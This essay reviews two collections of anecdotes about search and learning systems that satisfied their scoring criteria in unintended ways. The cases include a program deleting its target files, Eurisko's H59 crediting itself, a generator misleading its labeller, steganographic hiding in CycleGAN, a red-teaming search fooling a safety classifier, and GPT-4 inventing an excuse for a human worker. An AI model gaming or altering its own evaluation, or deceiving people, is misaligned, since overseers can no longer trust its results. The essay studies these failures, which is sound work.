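*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, designs and simulated creatures by mutation and selection. Lehman and colleagues requested anecdotes on the field's mailing lists, chose these from 90 submissions, and made the contributors co-authors. They call the result a "greatest hits" collection. It covers fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing, bugs that a search exploited, legitimate solutions that nobody expected, and resemblances to biology.

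The sequel, *AI Finds A Way*, appeared in August 2026 and covers machine learning in general. Dharna and colleagues asked for cases in which AI surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". They circulated the call through their own networks and on social media, and wrote directly to some researchers who had told them stories before. Ten of the 26 accounts come from published interviews, posts and papers. The other 16 count as newly documented, although several add details to results already in print. Roughly nine accounts concern systems that generate something, and most of the rest are about agents that play games or control machines.

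### Five generators and their repairs

**Jumping creatures.** Peter Krcah evolved simulated creatures to jump, at first scoring each by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. The usual result was a creature about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally the search produced a tall tower that never moved. Krcah then measured how high the block that started lowest rose above the ground, which a motionless tower cannot increase. Some scores rose nearly tenfold. Watching these creatures showed that they had a heavy head on a long pole, and that they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot up through the air. A toppling pole can raise its foot by roughly its own length, so a longer pole scores higher without any jumping.

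In 1994, Karl Sims rewarded simulated creatures for their average speed over the ground and got tall, rigid ones that gained speed by falling over. Lehman and colleagues report that he had to let each creature settle before measuring its speed.

**Carbon structures.** William Punch worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow cages called buckyballs. The fitness function was the physicists' well-tested model of the forces between atoms. The search placed every atom at the same point, which is impossible but had a very low energy in the model. The physicists patched the model and tried again. The next result violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. This is an extremal failure, like the level with a hundred enemies.

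**Program repair.** GenProg evolves patches for faulty programs and scores each patch by how many tests the patched program passes. For one faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which is never out of order. A test that the output contains the same numbers as the input would have ruled this out.

In another experiment, fitness measured how closely a program's output matched target files stored on the computer. After several generations, many programs received perfect scores at once, but the researchers inspected them and found that they were still broken. One program had deleted the target files, and without them the scoring code gave perfect scores to that program and all the others. Lehman and colleagues report that researchers dealt with such cases by rewriting the fitness function or forbidding certain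 behaviour.

Dharna and colleagues describe a failure of PAIRED, the method that rewards a level generator when a second agent outscores the learner. Dennis and colleagues had tried it on a robot-control task in which the generator changed the resistance of the robot's joints during each attempt. The generator appeared to apply much stronger forces to the learner than to the second agent, which raised its reward without teaching the learner anything. Dennis and colleagues noticed because training did not work. They suspected that the two agents moved differently enough for the generator to treat them differently, but they never fully established the mechanism, and the account doesn't mention a fix. The generator can't do this in PAIRED's maze tasks because it finishes each maze before either agent enters.

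**Programming puzzles.** ACES, a system by Julien Pourcel and colleagues (2024), has one language model write a Python puzzle and its solution for a requested mix of skills, such as recursion or string manipulation. If the code works, a second model reads it and labels which of ten skills the puzzle requires. The label determines the puzzle's cell in a MAP-Elites archive, and the system tries to fill every cell. Ten skills allow up to 1,024 combinations.

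When Pourcel and colleagues ran a test that started with only three puzzles, most of the cells filled up, but many of the puzzles were simple scripts under a comment listing advanced skills that the code didn't use. The labeller had copied its labels from these comments, so they fixed the problem by showing it only the solution, without the comment.

The generator's instructions named the skills, so it would be ordinary for a language model to repeat them in a comment. The archive then kept any puzzle whose comment put it in an empty cell. This selection would fill the archive with false labels even if nothing in the system represented them as false. That explanation is simpler than Dharna and colleagues' description of the generator as lying.

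### Eurisko's best rule

The oldest case here dates from 1983. Douglas Lenat built Eurisko to discover new concepts and new heuristics, which are rules of thumb for making further discoveries. Each heuristic had a "worth" of up to about 1,000, which recorded how useful it had been. Lenat recalls in *EURISKO* that one of the first heuristics the program produced, H59, quickly reached 999. The researchers were excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. They monitored it and found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

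Eurisko routinely gave rules credit. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, each concept had a slot for its creator. At first, every slot contained Lenat's name, but as the program ran, more and more contained the name of a rule. H59 met the criterion of being credited with good discoveries without making any.

Eurisko's rules could alter any part of the program, including any check on which rules could claim credit, so Lenat set aside a small core of code that the rest of the system could not modify. Protecting the target files in the same way would have prevented their deletion.

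Lenat's report is first-hand and appeared within a few years of the event, but it is one paragraph long. According to LessWrong's entry on Eurisko, the code remained unreleased until Lenat's death in 2023, so outsiders could not compare the report with the program.

### Exploit or invention

Eurisko also designed a fleet for a 1981 tournament of *Traveller*, a space war game with more than 100 pages of rules. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet won with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons.

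Some of Eurisko's ship designs relied on quirks of the tournament rules in ways the rule writers had not intended. A hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 99 would drop to 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat says that the program had found loopholes rather than insights into naval warfare, and that this was fine because the goal was to win the tournament. The organisers were displeased and changed the rules, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

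*Mechanic Miner* (Cook, Colton and colleagues, 2013) deliberately looks for surprises of this kind. It searches a game's source code for new mechanics, meaning things the rules allow a player to do. According to Poldervaart, who re-implemented part of the system, it uses reflection, which lets a running program examine and change its own code. A genetic algorithm evolves candidate mechanics, and a game-playing algorithm tests each one. The search found some mechanics that its author had not foreseen.

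Suppose a level contains a wall too high to jump over, and a mechanic passes if the algorithm can use it to reach the exit. These three invented mechanics would all pass:

- Pressing a button reverses gravity.
- Pressing a button lets the player walk through walls.
- Pressing a button moves the player to the exit.

The first is a good invention, and *VVVVVV*, a 2010 game that Cook and colleagues cite, is built around it. The second ruins this level but could make a good puzzle in another, for instance if the player also fell through floors. The third leaves nothing to play. All three come from altering the code, and any of them might surprise the designer, so distinguishing them again requires an intention stated beforehand, such as giving players a new way past obstacles that still takes some skill.

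Whether a discovery counts as an exploit can depend on what the designer wants. In an OpenAI experiment that Dharna and colleagues include, simulated agents playing hide-and-seek learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to their opponents' shelter, because the simulation let them push themselves along without touching the ground. The researchers had wanted strategies that a person might try, so for them this was an exploit, but a designer searching for new mechanics might have kept it.

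The game-playing algorithm can't make this judgement. *Mechanic Maker 2.0* (2023) also objects that planners are poor stand-ins for players, because people have to learn new rules by trial and error. A mechanic that works only in one exact sequence of moves could pass the test but be too hard for a person to learn.

Cook's *Pixie* presents a later system that works with any project made in the Unity game engine and lets designers annotate their code to narrow the search. A designer could exclude the player's position from the search, which would rule out the jump to the exit but also any interesting form of teleportation.

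### What a case report can establish

One genuine case proves that a failure is possible, and a good report also explains how it happened. Dharna and colleagues describe an image generator, CycleGAN, that turned aerial photographs into maps and back. Its score depended partly on how closely the reconstructed photograph matched the original. In one example, the reconstruction perfectly reproduced a pattern of dots on a white roof, although the map showed plain grey there. Casey Chu and colleagues found that the generator had encoded the missing detail in the map as a signal too faint to see. The report on PAIRED, by contrast, describes a failure but only suggests a mechanism.

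A repair can test whether a fault was diagnosed correctly. For example, if hiding the comments from a labeller stops the false labels, the comments were probably the cause. But Krcah's second fitness function shows that a repair can fix the fault it targets and still leave the criterion exploitable in another way.

Stories also change as people retell them. In 2023, news reports described GPT-4 as hiring a person on its own initiative to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out programs. In the fuller account, researchers had suggested hiring someone, supplied the login and relayed the messages, although the model made up the excuse it gave the worker. This is a good reason to prefer first-hand accounts, as both collections do.

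Neither collection can show how common such failures are, because nobody has counted the projects from which the anecdotes came. People whose runs were uneventful had no reason to answer a call for surprising stories. Even the successes were included because they were unexpected. Peter Bentley's evolved tables, for example, appear in the 2018 collection because professional designers had told him that a computer could not invent a table. He rewarded flat tops, stability under a load and low weight, and one of the resulting tables stayed in use for nearly two decades.

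Published papers have the opposite bias from the collections, which overrepresent striking failures. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually report only their final, successful experiments and treat earlier exploits as bugs to fix, so papers leave out many failures. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, but such a survey would still miss exploits that nobody noticed.

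Most of the routes in these reports also turned up in the experiments described earlier:

| Route to a high score | Case report | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A trivial design satisfies the formula | Towers and toppling poles | Maps with no reachable food that counted as balanced |
| The search goes where a model is inaccurate | Carbon atoms at a single point | Crystals with few known competitors; pictures that fool classifiers |
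| The output influences the judge | Comments that the puzzle labeller copied | The placeholder that a judge filled in |
| The output alters the scoring system | Deleted target files; H59 | None |
| The generator treats two test players differently | PAIRED's robot | None |

The agreement in the first three rows makes it less likely that the anecdotes are freak events. The experiments also provide comparisons that the anecdotes lack. For example, Pu and colleagues ran their Python training both with and without the gate that screened tasks.

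The fourth row has no experimental counterpart, probably because the generators made grids of tiles, which cannot delete files as a program can. Designers of level generators can therefore worry less about this route, unless a language model writes the generator or the game's rules as code.

### Whether foundation models make it worse

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. Dharna and colleagues argue that such models do not cure these failures and can even "supercharge" them, though one might hope the models had absorbed enough common sense to avoid absurd solutions.

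They argue, in part, that a more capable search reaches rarer exploits. In the dungeon game *NetHack*, researchers trained an agent with a reward based on a language model's sense of progress. The agent's task was to find a character called the Oracle, who is several levels down. It met the success criterion in an unprecedented 40% of attempts, but it did so on the first level, by eating a monster that causes hallucinations and waiting until another monster looked like the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this trick.

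Foundation models also give generators new things to exploit. Rainbow Teaming searched for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, using a classifier's probability that an answer was unsafe as the fitness function. Some prompts were so strange that the classifier labelled safe answers unsafe, and its archive filled with useless prompts.

FunSearch has a language model write programs, and another program scores the results. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, recalls candidate programs that altered their own inputs or returned the wrong type of number. One candidate found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match. Novikov thinks that asking for code probably leads to more of these exploits than asking for simpler objects.

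The strongest argument against attributing this behaviour to foundation models is that two older systems, Eurisko and the program that deleted its target files, did much the same without one. The cause may instead be output that can act on its own evaluation. None of the cases compares generators with and without a foundation model on the same criterion under otherwise equal conditions. The 2022 experiment on over-optimisation did vary the generator's size, and the larger generator exploited its judge no more than the smaller one did.

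Human knowledge built into a model can also prevent an exploit. One agent, trained on videos of people playing *Minecraft*, found a glitch that earned it the reward for crafting an item without crafting it. A version whose training had concentrated on the first few minutes of human play did not exploit the glitch, and the researchers suspect that it had learned the basic steps better.

The known repairs were also simple, though they depended on somebody noticing the problem. Pourcel and colleagues hid the comments, and Rainbow Teaming switched to a judge that compares answers, which proved harder to exploit. Both repairs kept a model as the judge.

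The cases therefore support the claim that foundation models open up new ways to exploit criteria and can find obscure ones, but "supercharge" is too strong, because nobody has shown that they raise the overall rate of failure. Foundation models can also be very productive when the check is exact. FunSearch produced the largest improvement in 20 years to a known bound in the cap set problem, a mathematical puzzle about choosing as many points as possible with no three in a line. A program can verify every candidate set, so a set that breaks the rule gets no credit.
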